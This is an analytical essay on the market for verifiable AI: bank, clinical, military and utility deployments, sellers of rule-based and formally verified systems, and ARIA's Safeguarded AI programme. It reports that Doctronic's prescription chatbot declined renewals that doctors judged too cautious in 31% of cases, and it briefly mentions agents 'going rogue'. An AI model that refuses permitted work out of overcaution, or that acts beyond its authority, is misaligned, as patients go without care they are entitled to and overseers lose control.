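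Doctors also ask language models clinical questions. OpenEvidence, one of the most widely used services in the US, cites medical journals in its answers. It earns money from advertising. Because clinicians use it for free, they can put less pressure on the company to offer stronger guarantees. If a doctor follows a wrong answer, the patient suffers the harm and the doctor may face a malpractice claim.

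Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual arrangement by having a language model check its clinicians. The model read the record during each visit and warned about possible mistakes, and the clinician decided what to do. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits, Penda and OpenAI found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI's model powered the tool, so the company had an interest in a good result. Checking clinicians is a sensible use for an unreliable product, because a false warning mostly wastes some of the clinician's time. If the model misses a mistake, the patient is no worse off than without the tool, unless the clinician has become less careful.

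### Prescriptions from a chatbot in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting the company Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity and location, asks structured questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and checks for reasons not to renew. It passes doubtful cases to a clinician and sends the rest to a pharmacy. Patients pay $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore.

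The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows Doctronic's system to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start new treatments, change existing ones or handle controlled drugs. Doctronic limited the system to 191 common medicines and excluded all injectables, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A short program could enforce a list like that without interpreting the chatbot's text, so this part of the system could be verified with little effort.

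The plan is to remove the doctors in stages. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, as the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) stressed in a letter to worried doctors. In the second, Doctronic will review 10% of cases, and in the third, a random sample. In July, Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*), but in August the pilot was still in its first phase.

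Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI declined the other 28%, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious.

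Applied to 1,000 requests, those rates give the following numbers:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor hesitated but the second approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved the renewal | 22 |
| AI declined and doctors agreed | 193 |
| AI declined and doctors thought it too cautious | 87 |

If doctors reviewed only a random 10% of the renewals, they would see about two of the 22 that neither doctor approved. The other 20 or so would go to a pharmacist without a doctor's review, though most of them might be harmless. Utah's AI office said in the spring that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the disagreements it had seen involved at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But the sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review.

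One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more of the requests it now declines. That would please patients, but unless the system became more accurate, it would also wrongly approve more requests.

The fee helps explain why the company wants to do without routine review. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour (an invented figure), two minutes of review would cost $4, the entire fee. With a 10% sample, review would cost an average of 40 cents.

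A pharmacist can refuse to fill a prescription renewal and a doctor can cancel it, but nobody can undo a dose the patient has taken. Doctronic said at the launch that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI, so it has at least accepted that it may have to pay.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state continued the pilot and formed a working group with the board.

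Utah made the chatbot's autonomy depend on a record of safe use, so reliability mattered in its decision. The record consists of agreement rates, incident reports and an outside attempt to break the system, which found possible weaknesses, but no one asked for a proof. Routine renewal is one of the few medical tasks where a rule-based replacement is plausible, because clinics already write refill protocols as rules and the chatbot's questionnaire has a fixed structure. A rule engine would handle fewer unusual answers, but it could pass those to a doctor, as the chatbot does.

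### The Pentagon and a seller that objected

The US Defense Department, the largest military buyer, has mostly bought language models, although armed forces might seem the best customers for verifiable AI because of the harm their errors can cause. In mid-2025, the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI, including agents, for national security work.

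In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. They use it for unclassified work, mostly research, document preparation and analysis, and a person usually reads the result before anyone acts on it. The Pentagon's announcement presented Gemini's connection to Google Search as a way to reduce hallucinations. Such a connection is easy to add, but it does not guarantee that the answers are correct.

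Some military uses are far more dangerous. In March 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that US forces had used Claude, as part of Palantir's Maven system, to suggest and rank targets in the war with Iran. Officers still decided what to strike. Nobody can undo a strike, and the people harmed by a mistaken one have almost no way to make the US government pay, because American law exempts combat from most damage claims. In the buyer's model, b is close to zero. Officers have moral and military reasons to avoid such mistakes, but they don't face the financial pressure that a bank does.

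Reliability was also an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, though there the seller raised it. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it didn't plan to use Claude for either, but wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying that today's most advanced AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

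The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a risk to its supply chain. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement for classified work, with similar limits on use and with safety software that OpenAI would run. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investors' guide, reports that a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Anthropic had filed a second challenge in a Washington appeals court.

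In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Pentagon's leaders judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. That may be a rational choice for a military that expects its rivals to adopt AI quickly, and it is the choice the ARIA thesis predicts for a player who expects the other side to race.

The dispute is weak evidence about verifiable AI, because no one was offering the Pentagon a verified model with Claude's abilities. It does count against the assumption that a buyer whose errors kill people will insist on more assurance than the seller offers. Long-standing Pentagon policy, however, requires that autonomous weapons be rigorously verified and realistically tested, and that commanders be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. So the department may ask for much more evidence if it tries to put a language model in charge of a weapon.

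### Utilities use the models for paperwork

Power companies have bought language models mostly to handle documents. At Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant, the operator PG&E uses a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon to search the plant's enormous collection of technical records. An engineer reads what the tool finds. The main danger is that the tool misses a document and the engineer works from incomplete information. Other safeguards at the plant may or may not catch the resulting error.

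California's grid operator announced in 2025 that it would try out software that reads and summarises reports of equipment outages. Engineers had been searching these reports by keyword, and they still decide how to run the grid. An unnamed European energy company uses Claude to help check footage from workers' body cameras for compliance, at a rate of 1,000 cases a week, according to Indicium AI. An error in these checks could lead to unfair treatment of an employee or customer but couldn't cause a blackout.

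Conventional systems still control the equipment itself. When a power line has a fault, a protective relay follows fixed logic to disconnect it within a fraction of a second. A reactor's protection system likewise shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a set limit. Unreliability is one reason language models don't do these jobs. Another is speed, since a model that takes two seconds to answer would be too slow to protect a power line even if it never made a mistake.

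Governments want to keep this division. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in countries including Australia and the UK published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. They advised that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions there, and that operators should keep people in charge and have a safe state to fall back on if the AI fails. The guidance isn't binding, but a utility that ignored it would struggle to defend that choice after an accident.

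The sorting explanation works best for utilities. But they already own their control systems, have used them for decades and know how to maintain them, so keeping an old relay earns nothing for a company that wants to sell verifiable AI.

### Human sign-off predicts more than reversibility

The main deployments compare as follows:

| What the AI does | Who checks first? | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Who bears the cost? |
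|---|---|---|---|
| Advises bank staff during calls | The employee | Usually | The bank or its customer |
| Prepares money-laundering cases | An investigator | Not once the money is gone | The bank and victims of crime |
| Moves a customer's deposits | Banks bar outside agents | Often | Unsettled |
| Drafts clinical notes | The clinician | Yes, until someone acts on them | The patient, clinician or hospital |
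| Renews prescriptions in Utah | A doctor, for now | Only before the patient takes the drug | The patient or Doctronic's insurer |
| Suggests military targets | Officers | No | The people struck |
| Summarises grid outages | Engineers | Yes, until someone acts on them | The utility and its customers |

The sorting explanation is right that a person approves the output before it takes effect in nearly every case, but whether anyone can undo the result matters much less. Banks use language models to investigate money laundering and armed forces use them to choose targets, although mistakes in either can be permanent. Yet US banks won't let an outside agent move a customer's money, even between accounts in the customer's own name, although such transfers are usually easy to reverse.

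Buyers seem to care mainly about whether somebody will be accountable for the decision. An investigator, a doctor or an officer can take responsibility for it, and the organisation's rules already cover what happens when that person is wrong. Bank of America objects to outside agents largely because nobody has settled who is responsible when an agent is wrong. A proof wouldn't settle that, although it could help the parties agree on who should take the risk.

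That is discouraging for sellers of verifiable AI, because a reviewer's signature is familiar and easy to get. The signature is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, because reviewers tend to defer to AI. If buyers mostly want someone to be accountable, they may accept mediocre review for a long time.

Buyers of systems that rank military targets haven't waited for a verified one. Nobody sells a verified system for this task, or for writing doctors' notes, so these purchases can't show that buyers would reject one if it were available.

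### Agents put pressure on human review

Companies that sell agents want customers to give up some of this review. *Stop prompting, start delegating* (Ni, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of banking told a New York conference in June that the future lies in agents that work autonomously alongside employees. FIS plans further agents for fraud prevention, customer onboarding and credit decisions. A language model used in credit decisions would do work similar to that of the invented bank's mortgage software, where the law requires specific reasons for a refusal.

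Some large banks are moving in the same direction. Kell reports that Morgan Stanley is developing systems in which several agents work together, and that Citigroup introduced an AI wealth adviser in April. Bank of America's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, eventually wants agents that act on their own, but he has been more conservative about them and feels vindicated by recent incidents of agents going rogue. This is one of the clearest cases of a large buyer holding back because of how AI behaves, though he is waiting rather than buying something else.

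Human review gets harder as agents do more. Suppose a bank's agent completes 10,000 tasks a day and each takes five minutes to review. One person can review about 100 a day, so the bank must hire about 100 reviewers or leave work unchecked. Franzen reports that Anthropic warned investors that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. The company also said it was unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and whether contractual limits on liability would hold. Prospectuses list even unlikely risks, so the warning doesn't mean Anthropic expects these problems to be common, but a bank can't assume the law will treat an agent's mistake like a clerk's.

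Utah's pilot shows how the line is likely to move. A buyer starts by reviewing every decision, measures how often reviewers agree with the AI, and then switches to checking a sample, so nobody has to decide in advance that the AI is safe enough to act alone. This is a reasonable way to learn about frequent errors, but it is poor at detecting rare, serious ones. If one prescription renewal in 10,000 were dangerous, doctors who reviewed 5,000 would have about a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous ones.

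The end of full review could create an opportunity for verified checks. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, advises banks to establish what agents may do, what happens if they make errors and who can intervene. Ordinary software can enforce some limits exactly. For example, a bank could block any payment above $1,000, or to an account the customer has never paid, without interpreting what the agent wrote. seL4 confined the helicopter's camera software in a similar way.

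Such limits help even if the agent is unreliable, but they leave a lot unchecked. An agent could still make 50 foolish payments of $900 to accounts the customer has used before. And banks have set payment limits for decades, so they may see no need to pay a specialist to prove that the limits work.

### What buyers did after things went wrong

Withdrawals of AI systems are a good test of what buyers want, because the buyers have recently seen the effects of an error. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff union said that calls were increasing. The bank apologised, admitted that it hadn't considered everything it should have, and offered the employees their jobs back.

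Klarna, a Swedish bank known for instalment loans, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 people. A year later, its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had reduced quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again while keeping the assistant.

In healthcare, the US National Eating Disorders Association took its chatbot, Tessa, offline in 2023 after it gave users dieting advice. Researchers had designed Tessa with prepared answers and tested it in a randomised trial. The company that ran it later added generative AI, a change the association said it hadn't approved. Tessa's original design was close to assurable, but the evidence for it no longer applied once the company changed the software. Buyers who pay for assurance therefore also need a way to confirm that the system they run is still the one that was checked.

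Both banks went back to human staff, at least in part, and the association shut its chatbot down. None of the three publicly replaced the AI with a verifiable system. Three cases is a small sample, and organisations have good reason to keep quiet about tools they abandon, so some buyers may have switched to a rule engine without announcing it. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was a much bigger withdrawal, but it didn't result from an error by Claude, and the department turned to other companies' language models.

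## How sellers of verifiable AI have fared

Buyers who give up on language models can switch to verifiable systems only if someone sells them. Several companies sell some form of verifiable AI, and a few have large banks or the Pentagon as customers. But most of their products either contain a language model or check the work of one. ARIA wanted to learn whether there was also a market for systems more separate from language models, but it changed course before it had an answer.

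### Amazon's customers for verified checks

Amazon sells its automated reasoning checks through Bedrock, its cloud service that also provides language models. According to AWS, customers can also apply the checks to models from other companies, including OpenAI and Google.

In April 2026 Amazon published a post, reproduced in HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, that names three organisations using the product. One is Amazon's own delivery network, which installs charging points for electric vehicles. An expert used to spend about eight hours comparing each proposal with regional regulations and Amazon's technical specifications. Now Claude extracts the figures from the proposal, the check tests them against the rules, and the review takes minutes. Engineers still make the decision. The task is close to ideal for the product because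 the rules are explicit and most of the check's input is a list of measurements.

The carmaker Lucid Motors used the check on financial forecasts, which now take less than a minute instead of weeks. The guarantee is much weaker here, because a check can confirm that a forecast obeys a rule, such as regional sales adding up to the company total, but not that the forecast is accurate. First Education & Technology Group, which runs a learning system for schools, tests a chatbot's replies to students against ten logical rules on data protection and safety. The company reports that setting up rules takes up to 80% less work.

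These uses are real, but they aren't independent evidence of demand. Amazon is its own customer in one case, and the consultancy PwC, which works with Amazon on the product, built the other two. Amazon mentions utilities, insurers and financial institutions without naming any, and gives no sales figures. Regulated firms often prefer not to discuss their suppliers, so some may have bought the product without being named.

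Amazon also claims more in its marketing than in its product manual. According to the post, the check proves that an answer about an insurance claim is consistent with "every rule in the policy". The manual limits this to what the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student with a fake doctor's note expects to be able to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may approve the claim that the student can do so.

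A newer Amazon product, Policy in AgentCore, avoids part of this problem. Launched in December 2025, it limits what an AI agent can do with its tools, according to Runtime (2025). To make a payment, an agent has to supply an amount and an account number, so there is much less language to translate. A bank might want this kind of limit once it stops reviewing everything an agent does. Byron Cook told Runtime that the older reasoning tools were suited to critical work, but a customer had to find "five genius PhDs" to look after them. If so, Amazon is removing one of the main reasons that ordinary companies never bought formal verification.

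### Rule-based agents that need a language model

Augmented Intelligence (AUI), Elemental Cognition and Kognitos come closer to selling a replacement system. In their products, explicit rules or a solver determine what happens, and a neural network handles messy human input.

AUI's Apollo-1 is an agent for tasks such as customer service. A business using it states its facts, rules and permitted actions in AUI's symbolic language, and a language model interprets what customers write. AUI's *A different foundation for enterprise agents* lists production experience in automotive retail, travel insurance and several kinds of software. AUI has raised nearly $60 million since 2017. Its latest $20 million, in November 2025, came with a valuation cap of $750 million. The cap is the highest company value at which the investment will convert into shares, so investors did not necessarily think AUI was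 worth that much.

AUI has also gained customers by acquiring Quack AI. ContentEngine's *AUI Acquires Quack AI, Developer of AI Customer Service Agent Technology* reports that Quack AI served dozens of companies, including Artlist, Yotpo, WalkMe and Hologram. Those companies had chosen Quack AI's trainable support agents, not Apollo-1, so their number is weak evidence of demand for AUI's rules.

Elemental Cognition's software uses language models to interpret a request and a separate solver to satisfy it. Meyer (2024), in *Generative AI can't shake its reliability problem*, reports that Oneworld, an alliance of airlines, used the software for an AI travel agent. The company raised $60 million, according to Cointelegraph's *IBM Watson developer raises $60M for AI startup Elemental Cognition*. Its founder, David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team whose Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*,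 had left by the end of 2024.

Kognitos sells software that automates back-office work. Customers describe a process in English, and the software follows those steps and prompts a person when it encounters an exception. When it announced a $25 million funding round, Kognitos had customers in manufacturing, retail, logistics and telecommunications, and planned to use some of the money to expand into banking and healthcare. So it had built its business mostly outside the industries where optimists expect the strongest demand. The business directory Techlist lists its revenue as $13 million a year and its staff as 83, but such directories often rely on rough estimates.

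Kognitos calls its product "hallucination-free". This is fair in one sense, because software that executes a written process step by step won't invent a step, as a chatbot might. But Kognitos also advertises that its software handles emails, voicemails and images, and whatever interprets those can get them wrong. If a company requires a manager's approval for any invoice above $10,000 and the software reads $15,000 as $1,500, it will follow the process correctly and send the invoice through without approval.

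The same thing can happen in a travel agent built around a solver. A traveller writes that she must be home by the ninth, and the language model records the ninth as her departure date. The solver then finds an itinerary that obeys every fare rule and contains nothing invented, but it is useless to her because it gets her home on the tenth.

William Tunstall-Pedoe, the founder of Unlikely AI, told Meyer that systems combining neural networks with rules can reach "100% precision". Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, so a system can reach 100% by declining every difficult question. Amazon's check similarly had an excellent error rate but failed to approve most correct answers. A buyer would also need to know how many questions the system declined. Unlikely AI had raised $20 million at the time but hadn't yet revealed a product.

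Meyer notes that these systems are harder to scale because people have to set up and maintain the symbolic rules, and that they handle ambiguous language less well. The upkeep is a modest expense for a bank with one mortgage policy, but these limits may be the main reason to choose a language model alone if a bank wants help with everything its staff read and write.

Financial firms do pay for rules as part of a larger package. Taktile sells them a platform that combines rules, AI agents and human oversight for decisions such as lending and fraud prevention. Its customers include Monzo and Mercury, and it has raised $184 million, according to Goldman Sachs, one of its investors. That is slightly more than AUI, Elemental Cognition and Kognitos have raised combined. Taktile promises control over automated decisions, which is apparently easier to sell than the stronger promise of proof.

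### Proof as a product

Imandra provides the best evidence that regulated firms will buy formal verification. Its reasoning engine, which doesn't use a language model, takes a precise description of a system and either proves that it has a given property or produces a case in which it doesn't. Imandra's *Industrial formal verification for the age of AI* lists Goldman Sachs, Citi and the exchange operator Euronext as financial customers, and DARPA and the US Navy as government customers. Its work with Goldman Sachs goes back to 2017, according to OCaml's *Financial Compliance with Automated Reasoning*. The same article describes financial institutions replacing error-prone PDFs with formal specifications.

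Those customers bought proof before generative AI made it popular. However, they bought it for software such as trading systems, where the rules about when someone may cancel an order already have to be exact. That is a smaller step than buying a verified system for a task people now give to a language model. A list of customers also doesn't show how much each one spends. Imandra's $5 million seed round, reported by A-Team Insight, suggests the business started small.

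*Imandra* (2026), a profile published by the World Federation of Exchanges, also uses promotional language, calling the areas of a business that Imandra has verified "error-free". Verification rules out only violations of the properties that somebody specified.

Imandra now sells a tool that works inside Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, so that coding assistants can check their changes before anyone uses them. The more code these assistants write, the more there is to verify. Imandra may therefore grow because its customers use language models rather than avoid them.

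Code Metal has the largest known contract. The company uses AI to translate old software into other programming languages and checks the result. *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming* (Fore, 2026) reports that about 75% of the company's business is in defence and that it has worked with the US Air Force, Raytheon, L3Harris and Boeing. Code Metal employs 123 people, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

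Code Metal's chief executive, Peter Morales, has said that with its current translation pipelines "there's no way to generate an error", because the software reports failure if it can't complete a translation. But MassRobotics' *Code Metal raises $125 million to rewrite the defense industry's code* describes software that generates test harnesses at each step, and says the company is reluctant to discuss its methods. If the checks are only tests, they can't support Morales's claim, which would require a proof that the old and new programs always behave alike.

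It is also unclear how much of the $80 million is for verification. The contract is for making WarMatrix, a wargaming system, accessible to AI, and planners expect analyses to take days instead of months. Code Metal usually charges by the lines of code translated or the development time saved. The Pentagon surely wants translations without new bugs, but it may care more about speed than reliability.

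Investors have put far more into companies that hope to prove AI-written code correct than into sellers of rule-based agents. Axiom Math raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Sacra's analyst profile *Axiom Math*, written before that round, found that the company had no revenue. Its rival Harmonic reached a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to The Star's *AI writes buggy code. A silicon valley startup wants to fix It* (2026), and Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since invested in it. Axiom raised more in its March round than AUI, Elemental Cognition and Kognitos have ever raised combined, so investors seem to expect more from verified output than from rule-based agents.

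In *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026), Axiom's lead investor, Menlo Ventures, puts the traditional market for formal verification in the low single-digit billions of dollars. It says the market stayed small because the work required experts and very long proofs. Menlo is betting that automation will extend the market to all AI-written code that matters. This is plausible to the extent that cost limited demand. But Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out to the *New York Times* that people can't always specify what it means for code to be correct.

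Menlo also asserts that Axiom's AI "cannot hallucinate". Logical Intelligence, another seller, concedes in *Automatic formal verification for code generation* that formal verification's guarantee is "narrower than people sometimes assume".

The established products compare as follows:

| Product | What it guarantees | Where a language model comes in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks | An answer follows from the written rules, if the translation is right | Writes and translates the answer | Three named users, one of them Amazon |
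| Apollo-1 | The agent acts within declared rules | Interprets the customer's words | Nearly $60 million raised |
| Elemental Cognition | A plan meets the stated constraints | Interprets the request | $60 million raised |
| Kognitos | Work follows the written process | Kognitos says only "modern AI" | About $13 million a year, by one estimate |
| Imandra | A system has the specified properties | Outside the prover, in coding assistants | Named banks, exchanges and government agencies |

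AUI, Elemental Cognition and Kognitos have together raised about $174 million since they were founded, which is less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Fortune reported in November, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion. That works out to about $185 million a day. If the estimate of Kognitos's annual revenue is right, Anthropic brings in that much in less than two hours.

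The comparison is unfair to the smaller companies in one respect, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from work in which nobody would pay for a proof. But it still gives an idea of how far these sellers are from influencing what a leading laboratory builds. ARIA hoped that safe designs would earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could. Five percent of Anthropic's revenue alone would be $850 million a quarter, compared with roughly $3 million for Kognitos.

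### What ARIA tried and what it stopped

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million of public money and didn't need to make a profit. Under its original plan, mathematicians would create a language for describing real-world systems and safety requirements. A new non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop machine learning that could produce solutions with proofs. Other teams would then use the resulting gatekeeper.

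The applications part of Dalrymple's programme began with a call for proposals seeking organisations that wanted to use the gatekeeper in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. One team the programme funded, SAILS, worked on logistics and was led by the chief executive and the technology chief of the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, mathematically modelled the processes they described, and picked out the most promising uses. ARIA reports that the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

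Eighty interviews are respectable market research, and they can show that people in the industry have problems a verified system might solve, such as drugs that arrive late, but not that a drug company will pay for one. ARIA doesn't mention a sale in its account of the team's progress.

The machine-learning award ended first. ARIA had offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. In November 2025, with the deadline close, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the skills the £18 million was meant to pay for would arrive "by default". According to ARIA's interview with him, the agency's technology chief asked why they shouldn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

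ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the applications work, which would have funded cyber-physical uses, in which software controls physical processes. It let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few. The programme page gives a different reason for this cancellation: rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The page also announces that Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role.

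If only a few companies had the most dangerous models, governments could require everyone else to use them through a gatekeeper. But once people can download comparable models, a gatekeeper restrains only those who choose to use one. A convincing demonstration in a power grid would then no longer lead to the safety benefit ARIA wanted, even if it satisfied the grid operator.

In May 2026, Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would instead help society withstand advanced AI. The £18 million went into open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. The first use is cybersecurity, where attackers also have better AI and where HACMS had already shown that verified components could withstand skilled hackers. Uses in energy, supply chains and clinical trials are still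 planned for later.

By December 2026, the programme that Dalrymple launched was accepting proposals for security software on a rolling basis. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build. ARIA hadn't yet announced the winners of the previous funding round.

### Did the hope fail, or did demand move?

Sceptics can reasonably cite ARIA's change of course as evidence for their view. The public agency had the money to develop an alternative to mainstream AI, but decided before building one that frontier models would do the job better. If a funder with no shareholders won't pay for an alternative, it is hard to see why a bank would. ARIA also no longer expects the wider agreement that would have made gatekeepers normal.

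Optimists can answer that demand for assurance has moved to a better product, verified software. AI agents now write code faster than people can review it, and proofs let people trust that code without trusting the agent. A utility that would never have bought a special-purpose AI might well buy a verified firewall, which Dalrymple named as his leading candidate for a first demonstration. Ammann still expects verified systems to let organisations use AI for work they currently keep away from it.

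The second reading better fits ARIA's stated reasons for stopping, which were that models had improved too fast and agreement looked too distant. ARIA didn't report that hospitals or grid operators had rejected the product. Dalrymple's third doubt, that the economy would only adopt mainstream AI, was supposed to be dispelled once an organisation kept a verified system in production. ARIA cancelled the phase most likely to produce such an organisation, so the doubt was never properly tested.

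But only ARIA's own budget has moved, so "demand has moved" is also an overstatement. Public money will pay for the first verified security software, just as it would have paid for the first gatekeepers. Ammann's open questions include how verified products will reach real operations, through sales or otherwise, and whether to hold another applications call in 2027.

Even if the optimists are right about demand, the new plan loses much of its importance because it doesn't encourage anyone to develop a different kind of AI. If a grid operator buys control software that Claude wrote and proved correct, the software may be much safer, but the operator already has the assurance it wanted and Anthropic gets paid for the model.

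### Who gets paid for reliability

Laboratories that train language models can also sell reliability by making models that err less often. ARIA decided to wait for capabilities to arrive "by default", betting that the laboratories would deliver them.

The invented bank shows how this hurts a seller of verified checks. Errors that get past the reviewers cost the bank $2,500 each, or an average of $10 per task, and a $1 check saves $5 of that. If a laboratory then releases a model that errs in 0.5% of its answers instead of 2%, missed errors cost only $2.50 per task, so the bank saves $7.50 by upgrading. The $1 check would then save only $1.25, and the bank might not buy it.

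The bank would pay up to $7.50 more per task for the better model, but competition may keep the laboratory from charging that much. If rivals offer equally reliable models, the price will fall and the bank will keep most of the gain. The reliability premium could then disappear without the seller of checks getting any of it.

With the better model, a check pays for itself only if a missed error costs more than $2,000, up from $500. So as language models improve, sellers of checks are left with a smaller group of buyers whose errors are more expensive.

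Laboratories also have the advantage that customers already use their products. Sacra's analyst profile *Harmonic's Formal Verification Niche Threatened* argues that OpenAI and Google could build good-enough reasoning into tools people use every day, while Harmonic asks customers to adopt a separate system. An anonymous AI investor quoted in Upstarts Media's *Math-Whiz Startups Push A New Way* said that most AI-generated code will probably never be formally verified. Both claims are opinions, so neither is strong evidence.

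Forecasts that language models would reach a natural limit have held up poorly. In December 2024, Pieter den Hamer of the research firm Gartner told Meyer that the approach would "hit a dead end sooner or later". Within a year, Dalrymple was abandoning an £18 million award because the models kept exceeding his expectations.

Customers' reasons for choosing a supplier give some support to each side. Lucid's head of business finance praised the time saved and didn't mention proof. Boost Mobile's representative credited Kognitos's "hallucination-free AI", but also quoted a return of roughly 23 times the investment and called the speed "game-changing". The engineer at Amazon's delivery network came closest to the optimists' view. She valued recommendations that her colleagues could trace and verify, though she stressed that experts still made the decisions. Kognitos's chief executive, Binny Gill,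 says enterprises tell him they want AI they can govern, not AI "they have to hope works".

All of these statements come from publicity by sellers, who chose which customers to quote. None of the customers compares the product with a newer language model at the same price. A more telling account would come from a bank that had tried both kinds of system, found their error rates similar and still paid extra for the one with a proof. Such a bank would be paying for evidence it could show an examiner or a court, which an AI laboratory can't supply just by training a better model.

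Large software companies may also capture some of the premium. SAP trained a language model to write code in SAP's own programming language, and training alone got the model to about 80% accuracy. Adding a parser, a conventional program that rejects code with grammatical errors, raised accuracy to 99.8%, SAP's chief AI officer told Meyer. Grammatical code can still do the wrong thing, but SAP's customers would get the improvement in a product they already had, without having to look for a specialist. Amazon is in a similar position, since it can charge a customer for both Claude and the check on Claude.

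The specialists' technical lead may not last, because the big laboratories are also strong at mathematics. Harmonic's model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Upstarts Media reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also won gold. ARIA's toolkit may narrow the lead further, because Dalrymple expects laboratories to use it to train models that are better at proving things. Menlo, however, argued in March 2026 that standard language models could not replicate the way Axiom learns from its own verified proofs.

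Specialists may keep the work of specifying what counts as correct in a particular industry. Imandra has built separate reasoners for trading protocols and for the kind of engineering models that defence projects use. A general-purpose model could draft a specification for a stock exchange, but the exchange still needs someone who knows its rules well enough to notice omissions.
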